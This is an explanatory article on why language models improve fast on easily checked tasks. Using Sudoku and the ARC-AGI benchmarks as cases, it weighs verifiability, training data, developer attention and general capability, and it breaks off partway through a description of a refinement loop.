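# Puzzles and games that are easy to check but were not AI developers' targets: ARC-AGI, chess, Sudoku and generated puzzles

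## Four explanations for fast progress, and what an untargeted puzzle can test

Large language models are programs trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Since late 2024 they have improved faster in mathematics and programming than in most other fields. Researchers have offered several explanations, but these are hard to tell apart in mathematics and programming because all the suspected causes are at work in both.

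Ease of verification means how quickly, cheaply and reliably someone can tell whether a proposed answer is right. Software is the usual example, because running a program's tests quickly shows whether it passes them. Data coverage means how much material similar to the task was in a model's training data. Founder Collective's *Asymmetry of Verification*, an investor's note on a talk by the AI researcher Jason Wei, contrasts models' success on International Mathematical Olympiad problems with their trouble translating Tlingit, an Indigenous language of Alaska and Canada with little written text. Developer attention means deliberate effort by a model's makers to improve it on a task, through data, training environments or tuning. Companies that sell coding assistants put a lot of this effort into programming. General capability means skill that helps with many tasks, including ones nobody trained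 the model for, as when a model that has learned to test its intermediate steps in algebra also gets better at working out a seating plan.

Suppose a model's score on competition mathematics doubles in a year. Its developers had answer keys, many old problems and a commercial reason to use both, and the model also improved at most other things in that time. We would expect the higher score under any of the four explanations, so it doesn't help us choose between them.

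Some puzzles and games make it possible to separate the causes of fast progress. Anyone can check a finished Sudoku in a minute, but for years AI companies had no obvious reason to care whether their models could solve one. The same was largely true of puzzles that a program generates on demand and of ARC-AGI, a series of benchmarks (standardised tests) that the researcher François Chollet began in 2019 with small grid puzzles. Chess is a mixed case because written games have always been plentiful. Such a task is an untargeted domain if developers are not known to have trained for it during the period in question. They may still have done so, and that possibility complicates nearly every case.

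### How a checker becomes a teacher

Checking affects progress mainly through a training method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A program checks each of the model's answers, and training strengthens whatever produced the correct ones. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI and former head of AI at Tesla, writes in *2025 LLM Year in Review* (2025) that laboratories at the start of 2025 still built their models in three stages: pretraining on text, fine-tuning on example answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, where people's preferences supply the reward. He says the new method became a fourth major stage that year.

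For example, in a small Sudoku, the player must fill a four-by-four grid so that every row, column and two-by-two box contains the numbers 1 to 4 once each.

```
1 . | . 4
. . | 1 .
----+----
. 1 | . 3
4 . | . .
```

1. The model receives the grid as text and writes, say, sixteen separate attempts, each with its working and a completed grid at the end.
2. A program inspects each completed grid. It confirms that the six printed numbers are still in place and that all twelve groups (four rows, four columns, four boxes) are complete. It needs no answer key. An attempt whose top two rows read 1 3 2 4 and 2 4 1 3 fails, because the right-hand column then has two 3s.
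3. A correct grid earns 1 and any other grid earns 0. If two of the sixteen attempts are correct, the average reward is 0.125, so the correct attempts stand 0.875 above the average and the failures 0.125 below it.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that the text of the above-average attempts becomes more probable and the text of the others less so, in proportion to those gaps. Then comes the next puzzle.

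The ten empty cells can be filled in 4<sup>10</sup> ways, a little over a million, and only one is right. Finding it takes reasoning or a long search, but checking it takes only twelve short comparisons. Repeating the procedure over many thousands of puzzles also changes the working that the model writes before its answer. Karpathy describes models that learn to break a problem into intermediate calculations and go back over their own steps. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of such steps before it answers.

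Under the arithmetic in step 3, which belongs to one common version of the method, a puzzle doesn't change the model if all sixteen attempts fail, because every score equals the average of zero. Even a perfect checker therefore can't improve a model that never succeeds. Something else, such as related training data, general skill or easier starting puzzles, has to produce an occasional success first.

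Kim, in *Rethinking Verifiability*, also separates problems that include their own test from problems that someone can check only with privileged information, such as an answer key. Sudoku is the first kind, while a competition problem whose answer is a single number is the second, because checking that number without the key is almost as hard as deriving it. The key is available only during training, so a model trained this way has to apply what it learned to new problems without one. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), a study of language models as checkers of solutions, draws the same contrast. The time needed to solve a Sudoku grows exponentially with the size of the grid, but the time needed to check a solution grows only polynomially. Checking a factual answer requires essentially the same knowledge as giving one, which fits an earlier finding that models can improve themselves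 on Sudoku but not on factual recall.

### Verifier's law and its two claims

The best-known statement of the verification view is Wei's short essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (July 2025). Wei, who had helped create OpenAI's reasoning model o1, uses Sudoku as his first example of a task that is far easier to check than to do. His law is that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is both possible to solve and easy to verify. He gives no units for ease or verifiability, so "proportional to" means little more than "increases with".

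Wei breaks verifiability into five properties:

- objective truth: everyone agrees what a good solution is;
- speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds;
- scale: many checks can run at the same time;
- low noise: the result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution;
- continuous reward: a checker can rank several solutions to one problem, beyond passing or failing them.

Sudoku has all of these properties except the last, since a grid is either right or wrong. Wei's answer is that averaging many pass-or-fail results gives a graded score. He cares about these properties because, where they hold, a neural network can take a great many training steps and get a lot of signal from each one.

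The two sentences of the law make different claims. The training claim is that if someone trains a model on a task, a good checker will make the training go well. Wei equates the ability to verify solutions with the ability to build a training environment, but people may not build one. The forecast is that AI will solve these tasks, with no condition that anyone trains on them. Wei adds that he expects any solvable problem with all five properties to be solved in the next few years. The forecast follows from the training claim only if we also assume either that people will train on every such task or that general capability will rise far enough to cover the tasks they don't train on.

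If models still fail at an obscure pencil puzzle after five years, but nobody ever trained them on it, their failure therefore doesn't count against the training claim. A serious training attempt would count against the claim if it had a fast, reliable checker and a model that sometimes succeeded, yet got no further than comparable attempts on tasks without a good checker. The forecast is different, because a long failure on a solvable, checkable puzzle counts against it even if nobody trained on that puzzle, at least once "the next few years" have passed.

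Wei's evidence is that nearly all popular benchmarks of the past ten years have the first four properties, and that AI has solved most of them. This evidence is weaker than it looks because developers also compete on popular benchmarks, so almost all the tasks in his sample received high developer attention. The same list could therefore support the view that attention alone explains the progress.

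### Two rival formulations

Karpathy's initial view was close to Wei's. In *Verifiability* (November 2025), he called verifiability the feature that best predicts whether AI will automate a task, and asked whether a model could "practice" the task. To practice, a model must be able to start over, make many attempts and have them rewarded automatically. He listed "anything that looks like puzzles with correct answers" among the tasks on which models progress rapidly. In his view, progress on tasks that models can't practice depended on generalisation or on weaker means such as imitation.

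Five months later, in a talk at an investor's conference in April 2026, Karpathy added a condition. He said that uneven ability in language models seemed to come from some combination of "verifiable" plus "labs care". The wording appears in both the edited transcript he published himself, *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* (Karpathy, 2026), and a less edited one, *From Vibe Coding to Agentic Engineering* (2026). He argued that many verifiable environments probably never entered the training mix because ability in them is not worth much money. As an example of the labs' influence, he attributed GPT-4's improvement at chess to chess records in its training data. In a post on X at the end of the month, Karpathy (2026) wrote that revenue dictates what labs package into their reinforcement-learning data, and added that he was still not fully satisfied with the account.

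Karpathy still held the earlier view, though. In the same talk he said that verifiability makes a task tractable even if the labs aren't focusing on it, because an outsider can build the environment and train a model there. So "labs care" explains which abilities appear in released models, and "verifiable" explains which abilities anyone could add. A stronger version circulates as a rough formula, in which a spike in capability equals verifiability times training attention times data coverage times economic value. It comes from a summary that Karpathy had a language model write and posted above his transcript; he did not say it on stage. If the factors are multiplied, any one near zero makes the result near zero, which contradicts his remark about outsiders.

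ARC Prize (2025), the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI benchmarks, emphasises data where Karpathy emphasises the laboratories. In its December 2025 review of the year, it named two conditions under which reasoning systems can reliably automate a task with no new science: the underlying model has sufficient knowledge coverage of the task, and the task provides a verifiable feedback signal. On this account, developers' attention matters only because collecting knowledge and building checkers is expensive, specialised work, and many problems that meet both conditions in principle are not worth the expense today. A checker alone is therefore not enough, whereas Wei's law includes no condition about prior knowledge. The foundation finds it odd that AI reasoning depends on knowledge coverage, because in its view human reasoning is not tied to knowledge in this way.

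### What the explanations predict

The four explanations lead to different predictions about a puzzle that is easy to check, that resembles little in the training data, and that no developer has worked on.

| Explanation | When scores should rise | What should happen once someone trains on the puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of verification | No rise required while nobody trains on it; Wei's forecast adds a rise within some years | A fast rise, even without solutions written by people |
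| Data coverage | When similar material enters the training data, by design or by accident | A rise that depends on how many examples there are and how close they are; a checker alone adds little |
| Developer attention | After developers start work on the puzzle, and not before | A rise that dates from that work, with little change on neighbouring puzzles |
| General capability | With each stronger generation of models, in step with unrelated tasks | A modest extra gain, because scores were rising already |

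The middle column mostly tests general capability. If scores climb while a puzzle really is untargeted, neither attention nor direct training against a checker can be the cause. If scores stay flat through several generations of better models and then leap when someone trains on the puzzle, general capability was not enough, at least up to that point. Outsiders' experiments are especially useful here. If a university group trains a model on a puzzle the large companies ignored and the score rises sharply, the puzzle was tractable all along, and scores had been low because nobody had put in the effort.

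Data coverage is harder to isolate, because a program that can generate and check puzzles can also produce unlimited training examples. Examples are then scarce only until someone decides to generate them. Only ARC Prize's version of this explanation remains testable, which concerns what the model knew before the training began.

Puzzles of this kind can't show how much the checker contributes, because all of them have a good one. Measuring that requires weakening the checking while holding everything else constant, and two 2026 experiments that did so disagree. *SERA* (2026) trained coding agents on up to 7,400 recorded solutions that had passed checks of varying strictness, and reported that unchecked examples worked as well as strictly checked ones. However, the estimated effect was large and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.066), so the result doesn't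 rule out a difference. *DataPraxis* (2026) removed the checking step from a fixed set of 5,000 data-analysis examples, and scores fell from 55.1% to 50.0% on the DABStep benchmark and from 51.9 to 47.5 on JobBench. The lower scores were only slightly above those achieved with 2,000 examples from the normal pipeline. Both experiments used checking to filter examples for a model to imitate. In reinforcement learning the checker supplies the whole training signal, so neither result carries over directly.

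### Evidence that a domain was untargeted

All of this depends on knowing what each model was trained on, which laboratories rarely disclose. A developer's admission that it trained a model on a task is conclusive for that model, but a denial is weaker evidence, because a company can honestly say it never targeted a puzzle even if its web crawl collected thousands of worked examples.

Dates are better evidence, because a puzzle that a person or program created after a model's training data ends cannot have been in that data. A held-out test set, meaning tasks that the organisers keep from developers and use only for scoring, gives similar protection. But these safeguards cover only individual puzzles, and a model may still have trained on thousands of similar ones. ARC Prize now thinks that models can overfit even a well-designed private test, including its own, if the public tasks resemble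 it closely enough. It saw signs of ARC data in one model's reasoning, but says it cannot tell whether this happened "incidentally or intentionally".

Unusual patterns in scores can also be a sign that a model was trained on similar problems. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* found that problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, did not follow the trend across the other tasks, and it suggests that some models may have been trained on similar problems late in their training. A comparable test for a puzzle is to use new symbols, change the grid size or add a rule, and see whether the score drops. A steep drop suggests that the original score depended on familiarity with the format, though the new version could also simply be harder.

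Developers have little motive to target a puzzle that has no commercial value and no place in company announcements, so such a puzzle is plausibly neglected. By the end of 2025 ARC-AGI no longer fitted that description, since OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all reported scores on it when releasing models. It is also harder to presume that developers neglected puzzles in general, because Karpathy gives "math/code puzzles" as his example of the environments in which laboratories trained their models that year. Claims of neglect are therefore much easier to defend for models from before 2025 than for later ones, and they need to state a date and which developers they cover.

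## ARC-AGI-1: low scores for five years, then a jump in late 2024

François Chollet introduced the first ARC benchmark in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He wanted a test on which developers couldn't get a high score just by using unlimited training data, because neither they nor their systems would have seen the tasks before. Language models scored close to zero on it for the next four years, while companies made them much larger and better at other things. In December 2024 an OpenAI model scored 87.5%.

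### A simple task and two ways to check it

Each task has a hidden rule that turns one coloured grid into another. The solver sees about three demonstration pairs on average, each with an input grid and the output that the rule produces. It then gets a test grid and must construct the whole output grid, including its height and width. Grids measure up to 30 by 30 cells, and each cell has one of ten colours. The tasks require only what Chollet calls core knowledge, such as what counts as an object, how to count small numbers, and simple geometry. They don't depend on language or facts about the world.

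Cole and Osman (2025), in *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater*, give an example of an easy task. Simplified to two demonstrations, with R for red, B for blue, Y for yellow and O for orange, it looks like this:

```
Demonstration 1            Demonstration 2            Test
input        output        input        output        input
. . . . .    Y . Y . .     . . . . .    . . . . .     . . . . . .
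. R . . .    . R . . .     . . . . .    . . . O .     . B . . . .
. . . . .    Y . Y . .     . . . B .    . . O B O     . . . . . .
. . . . .    . . . . .     . . . . .    . . . O .     . . . . R .
. . . . .    . . . . .     . . . . .    . . . . .     . . . . . .
```

A red cell gets yellow cells at its four corners, and a blue cell gets orange cells on its four sides. The correct answer is therefore:

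```
. O . . . .
O B O . . .
. O . Y . Y
. . . . R .
. . . Y . Y
```

A solver can test this rule by applying it to both demonstration inputs and comparing the results with the outputs, cell by cell, which a computer does almost instantly. But a wrong rule can pass the same test. Suppose the solver decides that a coloured cell in the left half of the grid gets yellow corners and one in the right half gets orange sides. This rule reproduces both demonstrations, but on the test grid it puts yellow around the blue cell and orange around the red one. The solver can't detect the mistake without the answer key. Chollet anticipated this problem and didn't expect the simplest program that fits the demonstrations to work reliably on the test grid.

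Solvers can check their own work more easily on ARC than on a competition problem, but less easily than on Sudoku, because the demonstrations rule out most wrong ideas but not all. Developers who train on the public tasks don't have this problem, since the answers are public too. A grid with one wrong cell scores zero, the same as a blank one, so scores can hide gradual improvement.

Chollet's original collection had 400 training tasks and 600 evaluation tasks. He published 400 of the evaluation tasks and hid the other 200, which by 2024 formed two sets of 100. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that the "semi-private" set is used to test commercial models over the internet, which carries some risk of leaks, and the private set is used for contest entries that run offline. Two people who tried the original private tasks scored 97% and 98%, and between them they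 solved all 100.

The 800 public tasks have been online since 2019, so a model trained on web text may well have seen them. Little else resembled them at first. Chollet favoured tasks that are hard to generate automatically, but by 2024 outsiders had released a program that produces endless new examples of the 400 training tasks, and a separate collection of 400,000 ARC-like tasks.

### Scores from 2020 to 2024

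The table separates systems that contest teams built specifically for ARC from ordinary language models, which received the puzzles as text. The scores for GPT-4 and o3 come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), and the other scores come from Chollet and colleagues' report on the 2024 contest.

| Date | Best purpose-built system (private set) | Language models asked directly (semi-private set unless noted) |
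|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 20% | GPT-3: 0% (public evaluation tasks) |
| End of 2023 | 33% | GPT-4: near 0% (set not stated) |
| November 2024 | 55.5% | GPT-4o: 5%; Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 14%; o1-preview: 18% |
| December 2024 | – | o3 preview: 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more compute |

Chollet and colleagues take the flat scores as a sign that progress towards general intelligence stalled from 2020 to early 2024. The scores count against one form of the general-capability explanation, because larger models trained on more text didn't improve much at ARC. But the usual summary ("0% to 5% in four years") overstates the stall. In 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored almost three times as high as GPT-4o, and the tests of both models counted only one attempt per task, whereas the contest rules allow two.

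Purpose-built systems also improved slowly until 2024, but many of the tasks were easier than the winning scores suggest. When the organisers pooled all the 2020 entries, they found that 49% of the private tasks had been solved by at least one team. All of those teams used some form of brute-force search.

Few people worked on the benchmark in those years. The first contest, on the data-science site Kaggle, offered $20,000 and attracted 913 teams, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper on a later benchmark in the series. The Swiss laboratory Lab42 ran two more contests, in 2022 and 2023, each with $100,000 in prizes. Interest rose sharply in June 2024, when Chollet and the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop launched the ARC Prize contest with over $1 million in prizes, including $600,000 for the first team to reach 85%. The contest drew 1,430 teams and 17,789 entries in five months. At least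 seven organisations with more than $1 million in funding began working on ARC, and Chollet and colleagues also knew of internal efforts at several large corporate laboratories.

During those five months the best private-set score rose from 33% to 55.5%. MindsAI achieved both scores but couldn't win a prize because it kept its method secret, so first place went to the ARChitects with 53.5%. The timing fits the developer-attention explanation, although here the attention came mostly from outsiders. Some of the rise may also reflect repeated use of the same test. The 100 private tasks had not changed since 2019, and the organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on them to participants, who could learn a little about the hidden answers from each one.

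### How the purpose-built systems worked

The 2020 winner, known as icecuber, used program search. He wrote a library of small grid operations and had a computer try combinations of them until one turned the demonstration inputs into the right outputs. This needs no training data, but there are soon too many combinations to search. With 100 operations, there are 10,000 two-step programs and 100 million four-step ones. Most progress up to 2023 came from better libraries of operations, which could express a rule in fewer steps. The best single entry of this kind eventually reached 40%.

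A language model can narrow the search by proposing plausible programs. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write thousands of Python programs for each task, ran them on the demonstrations, and asked the model to repair the most promising failures. His system scored 43% on the semi-private set, compared with 5% for GPT-4o when asked for the answer directly. Chollet and colleagues estimate that the same approach would need about 100 million programs per task to reach 85%.

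MindsAI instead trained a language model to produce the output grid. Since 800 public tasks are few for training, Cole and Osman, who led the team, wrote programs that generate new puzzles by choosing grid operations and their settings at random. They trained the model to predict both the finished grid and the names of the operations, which worked better than predicting either alone. They also learned to give each generated puzzle extra demonstrations or detail, because when a puzzle's rule was ambiguous, the model learned to assume one interpretation instead of working out the rule from the examples.

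The largest gains came from training on the demonstrations of the test task itself, known as test-time training. Jack Cole and Mohamed Osman first used it on ARC in 2023. Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, describe an open version. For a task with three demonstrations, it works as follows:

1. The system sets aside one demonstration and treats its input as a test grid. The other two stay as demonstrations. The result is a practice task with a known answer, and the system can make three of them.
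2. It then makes variants. Two orders for the remaining demonstrations and eight rotations and reflections of the grids turn the three practice tasks into 48. Swapping colours consistently within a task produces more, up to a limit of 250 in most of the experiments.
3. It trains the model briefly on these practice tasks, changing only a small set of added weights.
4. It gives the model the real task in several rotated and reflected versions, turns the answers back to the original orientation, and submits the two most common ones.
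5. It discards the added weights before the next task.

Akyürek and colleagues first trained a model with one billion parameters (adjustable weights) on synthetic ARC tasks. Test-time training then raised its accuracy on 80 public evaluation tasks about sixfold. Without the rotations, reflections and colour swaps, the model solved 55% fewer tasks than with the full method. It solved 38% fewer when it trained on single input-output pairs, without the other demonstrations alongside. A model with eight billion parameters reached 53.0% on the full public evaluation set. Combined with a program-search system, it reached 61.9%, which the researchers describe as average human performance.

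The method relies on ARC being partly checkable, because every demonstration includes its own answer. ARC's shortage of data did little to prevent people from training systems for it once they started work. They turned a few hundred public tasks into hundreds of thousands of synthetic ones, and systems got a few hundred more practice examples from each hidden task they attempted.

### OpenAI's o3 preview

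On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model, and the foundation presented the model's ARC results alongside the announcement. The foundation had tested a preview version at two compute levels, which differed in how many separate attempts the model made at each task.

| | Lower compute | Higher compute |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per task | 6 | 1,024 |
| Semi-private set (100 tasks) | 75.7% | 87.5% |
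| Public evaluation set (400 tasks) | 82.8% | 91.5% |
| Tokens used on the semi-private set | 33.5 million | 5.7 billion |
| Cost per semi-private task | $26 | $4,560 |

Each attempt used roughly 56,000 tokens (words or fragments of words) at either compute level, about the length of a short novel. The costs are estimates, because OpenAI had not set a price for o3, and the foundation has revised them twice since. *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* (Willison, 2024) records the first published cost for the 400 public tasks at lower compute as $6,677, or about $17 per task. The foundation paid people roughly $5 per task.

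OpenAI disclosed that it had trained this version of o3 on 300 tasks, 75% of the public training set, so OpenAI, at least, had targeted ARC. That many tasks are enough to teach a model the format and the kinds of rule that Chollet liked to use. The disclosure doesn't show that the model had memorised answers, since the semi-private tasks were not public and each follows a different rule. ARC Prize had not tested a version of o3 without this training when it published the scores.

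The version of o3 that OpenAI released to the public in April 2025 came closest to that missing comparison. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that it scored 41% on the semi-private set at the low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. At the high setting, it returned answers to only 37 of the 100 tasks. It got 82% of those right, but ARC Prize excluded this result because the tasks it answered first tended to be easier.

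OpenAI said it had not directly trained the released model on ARC, although ARC Prize thinks some indirect exposure is likely because the tasks are public. But the two versions also differed in other ways. The released o3 was a different model that had less compute available per answer, could process images, and had extra tuning for chat and other products.

### Reasoning training, ARC data and compute

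Extra attempts explain the smallest part of the jump. Using 172 times the compute raised the preview's semi-private score by 11.8 points, but the preview already had most of its lead over earlier models with six attempts. Similarly, in the 2024 contest, entrants on the public leaderboard could spend about 1,000 times as much on computing as those on Kaggle, but their best score was 53.6%, compared with 55.5% on Kaggle. The effects of compute and reasoning are harder to separate within a single attempt, because reasoning training makes it worthwhile for a model to write 56,000 tokens before answering.

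The contribution of ARC data is the most uncertain. The preview at lower compute scored 22.7 points higher than the released o3 at its medium setting. At that setting, the released model returned no answer on seven tasks, which counted as wrong, so the gap might have been as small as 15.7 points if it had solved them all. The preview's extra compute and lack of product tuning probably explain some of the gap, so ARC training would account for only part of it. But if the released model was better in other ways, those improvements could hide a larger effect of the data. OpenAI could have resolved this by testing the same model trained with and without the 300 tasks.

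Reasoning training is therefore the most likely main cause. The released o3, which was not trained directly on ARC, still scored 53%, compared with 5% for GPT-4o and 14% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The first generation of reasoning models did not show this gain, though. OpenAI's o1-preview scored only four points more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the semi-private set, and both scored 21% on the public set. Kowatek's *OpenAI’s o3 shows remarkable progress on ARC-AGI, sparking debate on AI reasoning* gives 32% as the highest score for either o1-preview or the full o1.

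Greenblatt's result complicates this conclusion. He raised GPT-4o's score from 5% to 43% without any reasoning training, by adding a search and a check against the demonstrations. So a good part of the ability was already available in an older model, given the right procedure around it. ARC Prize guesses that o3 may do something similar internally, searching through many possible chains of reasoning with some kind of evaluator to guide it. OpenAI has not confirmed this. If the guess is right, the jump came from general training that taught the model to propose and test ideas, a skill that suits ARC especially well because the demonstrations let a solver catch its own mistakes.

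Models now score close to the maximum on ARC-AGI-1. The foundation has verified scores of 98% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at $0.52 per task, and 97.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, according to its July 2026 page on Opus 5. These scores can't show how models do on a puzzle that developers neglect, because developers were already targeting ARC by the end of 2025.

### CompressARC and the need for outside data

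ARC Prize believes that models need prior knowledge of a domain. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (Liao and Gu, 2025) tested how far a system could get without outside data. It used CompressARC, a neural network with 76,000 parameters that starts from random weights for each puzzle and trains on that puzzle alone.

CompressARC rests on the idea that the shortest complete description of a puzzle probably contains its rule. Someone could describe the red and blue example by listing the colour of every cell, but it takes less space to list the inputs and state the rule once. The rule also fills in the missing test output at no extra cost. Finding the shortest possible program is computationally infeasible, so Liao and Gu approximate the search with a neural network:

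1. The network receives random numbers as input and produces a guess for every grid in the puzzle, including the missing one.
2. The program computes a cost, which is roughly the information needed to specify the input plus the information needed to correct the network's errors on the known grids. (In the paper's notation these are a KL divergence and a cross-entropy.) The missing grid can take any value without adding to the cost.
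3. The program adjusts the weights and the distribution of the input numbers to lower the cost, and repeats this 2,000 times, which takes about 20 minutes.
4. Whatever the network now produces in place of the missing grid becomes the answer.

In one puzzle, the solver must colour boxes according to their direction from the centre. After 50 steps, the network reproduced the light-blue lines between the boxes. By step 350, it coloured the outer boxes correctly but had not settled on a colour for the middle one.

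CompressARC solved 20% of the public evaluation tasks and 34.75% of the training tasks. Its evaluation score is far below o3's, but it matches the winning score of 2020 (on a different set of tasks) and exceeds the 2024 score of GPT-4o, which had trained on a large share of the internet. A system can therefore solve at least a fifth of the public evaluation tasks without having seen anything similar.

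Liao and Gu designed CompressARC's network so that rotating a puzzle or swapping its colours changes the answer in the same way, and they gave it operations such as shifting a pattern by one cell. They used the public training tasks to refine these choices, although the network never trained on them. When they gave a standard image-processing network the same single-puzzle data, it solved 0.75% of the evaluation tasks. Most of CompressARC's score therefore depends on Liao and Gu's knowledge of what ARC puzzles look like. Brute-force search reached 40% on the private set with no training data, but it also relied on human knowledge, because people chose its operations by hand.

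Other small networks have scored higher without pretraining on text. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports 45% on ARC-AGI-1 for the Tiny Recursive Model, which has seven million parameters and which its author also tested on Sudoku. CompressARC's failures often follow from the operations built into it. In one training puzzle, a pattern must continue from the edge of the grid to the middle. CompressARC drew the first stretch correctly and then guessed the rest, because its layers can extend patterns only over short distances.

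## ARC-AGI-2: rapid gains after laboratories began reporting scores

ARC Prize released a second version of its benchmark in March 2025, three months after the o3 preview scored 87.5% on the first. It kept the same format, in which the solver sees a few demonstrations of a hidden rule on coloured grids and gets two attempts at each test grid. The best models scored about 3% that May. By July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 90.4%, so AI took little more than a year to do well on the new tasks, compared with five years for the originals.

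### Longer rules in the same format

Most tasks in the first version follow a single rule, such as "objects fall down". *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways the new tasks combine rules. In some, several rules apply at once and affect each other. In others, each step depends on the result of the one before, so a solver can't tell where a sixth object goes before placing the first five. A cue in the grid can also change the rule. In one task, the solver stacks shapes on the left or right depending on the colour of their outline.

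Some tasks define their own symbols. In one of them, coloured rectangles with holes serve as a key, and each gives the colour for shapes that have the same number of holes. A much smaller grid of this kind, with R for red, B for blue and G for green, could look like this:

```
Input                    Output
R R R . B B B B B        R R R . B B B B B
R . R . B . B . B        R . R . B . B . B
R R R . B B B B B        R R R . B B B B B
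- - - - - - - - -        - - - - - - - - -
G G G G G . G G G        B B B B B . R R R
G . G . G . G . G        B . B . B . R . R
G G G G G . G G G        B B B B B . R R R
```

The red shape in the key has one hole, so the green shape with one hole turns red. The green shape with two holes turns blue. The next grid in the same task might pair one hole with yellow, so the solver has to recognise that the top part is a key and read it again for each grid.

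Longer rules are especially hard for brute-force search. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, a survey of 82 approaches by Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026), puts the average number of steps in a rule at 1.3 in the first version and 2.7 in the second. The winning search program from 2020 scored 17% on the first version's semi-private tasks and 1.6% on the second's. As in the first version, a solver can test its rule against the demonstrations but not against the test grid.

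To select the tasks, ARC Prize tested many candidates on 407 people between November 2024 and May 2025. Participants worked alone at computers in a conference room and earned $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each task they solved. ARC Prize kept a task only if at least two people each solved one or more of its test grids within two attempts. Staff then looked for pairs of tasks that a single program could probably solve and removed the overlap. They divided the remaining tasks among the public, semi-private and private evaluation sets so that people's average accuracy on the three sets differed by at most one percentage point. They put newly written tasks mainly into the two hidden sets, which have 120 tasks each.

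ARC Prize gives human performance as 100% because at least two testers solved every evaluation task. Tasks were selected by that rule, so the figure is close to automatic and doesn't describe a typical person. Averaged by task, 75% of people's attempts succeeded, and Vahdati and colleagues put the average individual's score at 60%. Testers' performance had no clear relationship to their occupation, mathematical background or experience with puzzles. Chollet and colleagues report that testers took an average of 2.7 minutes per task, while *ARC-AGI-3* gives about five minutes, compared with 30 seconds for a task from the first version.

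### Scores from May 2025 to July 2026

The table separates plain models, which answer through their developer's own service, from refinement systems, which outsiders build by adding software around a model. Kaggle entries run offline, and ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* lists their budget as $50 for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents per task. The Kaggle score comes from the private set and the others from the semi-private set. Most of the later scores come from Vahdati and colleagues' survey, and the last one comes from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

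| Date | System | Type | Score | Cost per task | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 (medium) | Plain model | 3.0% | – | ARC Prize test |
| November 2025 | NVARC | Kaggle | 24.0% | $0.20 | Official contest score |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Plain model | 31% | $0.81 | ARC Prize baseline |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Plain model | 37.6% | $2.20 | Verified by ARC Prize |
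| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | Plain model | 45.1% | $77.16 | ARC Prize leaderboard, probably a preview |
| December 2025 | Poetiq with Gemini 3 Pro | Refinement | 54% | $30.57 | Verified by ARC Prize |
| December 2025 | Poetiq with Claude Opus 4.5 | Refinement | Similar to the row above | About $60 | Reported by Poetiq |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | Plain model | 54.2% | $15.72 | ARC Prize leaderboard |
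| By February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Plain model | 68.8% | $3.64 | ARC Prize leaderboard |
| By February 2026 | Land's combination of three models | Refinement | 72.9% | $38.90 | Public leaderboard |
| By February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | Plain model | 84.6% | $13.62 | ARC Prize leaderboard |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Plain model | 90.4% | – | ARC Prize result |

Chollet and colleagues don't treat scores under 5% as meaningful, because a crude shortcut can solve an occasional task. By that standard, no system had a meaningful score on ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025, not even those that were good at the original tasks. The ARChitects' entry from the 2024 contest scored 56% on the first version and 2.5% on the second, while o3 scored 53% and 3%.

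Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version of Google's model that reasons for longer, appears twice. Its earlier score, 45.1%, was probably one of the results that the leaderboard marks as unofficial previews, because ARC Prize's review of the year called Opus 4.5 the best verified commercial model even though Deep Think had already scored higher. By February 2026 Deep Think's score had almost doubled, at less than a fifth of the cost.

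Newer models lose less of their score when they move from the first version to the second. Vahdati and colleagues' own figures show a drop of 53% for Opus 4.5, 40% for GPT-5.2 Pro, 26% for Opus 4.6 and 12% for the later Deep Think. For Opus 5, which scored 97.5% on the first version, the drop is only 7%. Vahdati and colleagues nevertheless report that scores fall by a factor of two to three whatever the method, and conclude that current systems have a fundamental weakness in combining rules. If the weakness were fundamental to these models, the loss shouldn't have shrunk so quickly.

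The survey also attributes much of the gap between commercial models and Kaggle entries to spending on computing. But Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 33.6% at $0.23 per task, while the Kaggle winner scored 24% at $0.20, and three cents per task can't explain that difference. Google's much larger investment in training the model might explain it, and so might ARC material in the training data.

### Poetiq's refinement loop

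A refinement loop proposes an answer, then repeatedly checks it against feedback and revises it. Poetiq, an AI company, built such a loop around Gemini 3 Pro without retraining the model. It announced preliminary results on 20 November 2025, and ARC Prize later verified that the loop raised the model's score from 31% to 54%.

TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* describes Poetiq's method in outline, and ARC Prize explains how similar systems check their candidates. On the small grid above, a loop of this kind might run as follows:

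1. The system shows the model the demonstrations and asks for a rule in the form of a short program. The model proposes that each green shape takes the colour of the key shape above its left edge.
2. The system runs this program on the demonstration input and compares the result with the correct output, cell by cell. The left-hand green shape comes out red, but it should be blue.
3. The system sends the error back to the model. The model looks for the cause and writes a new program, which matches shapes by their number of holes.
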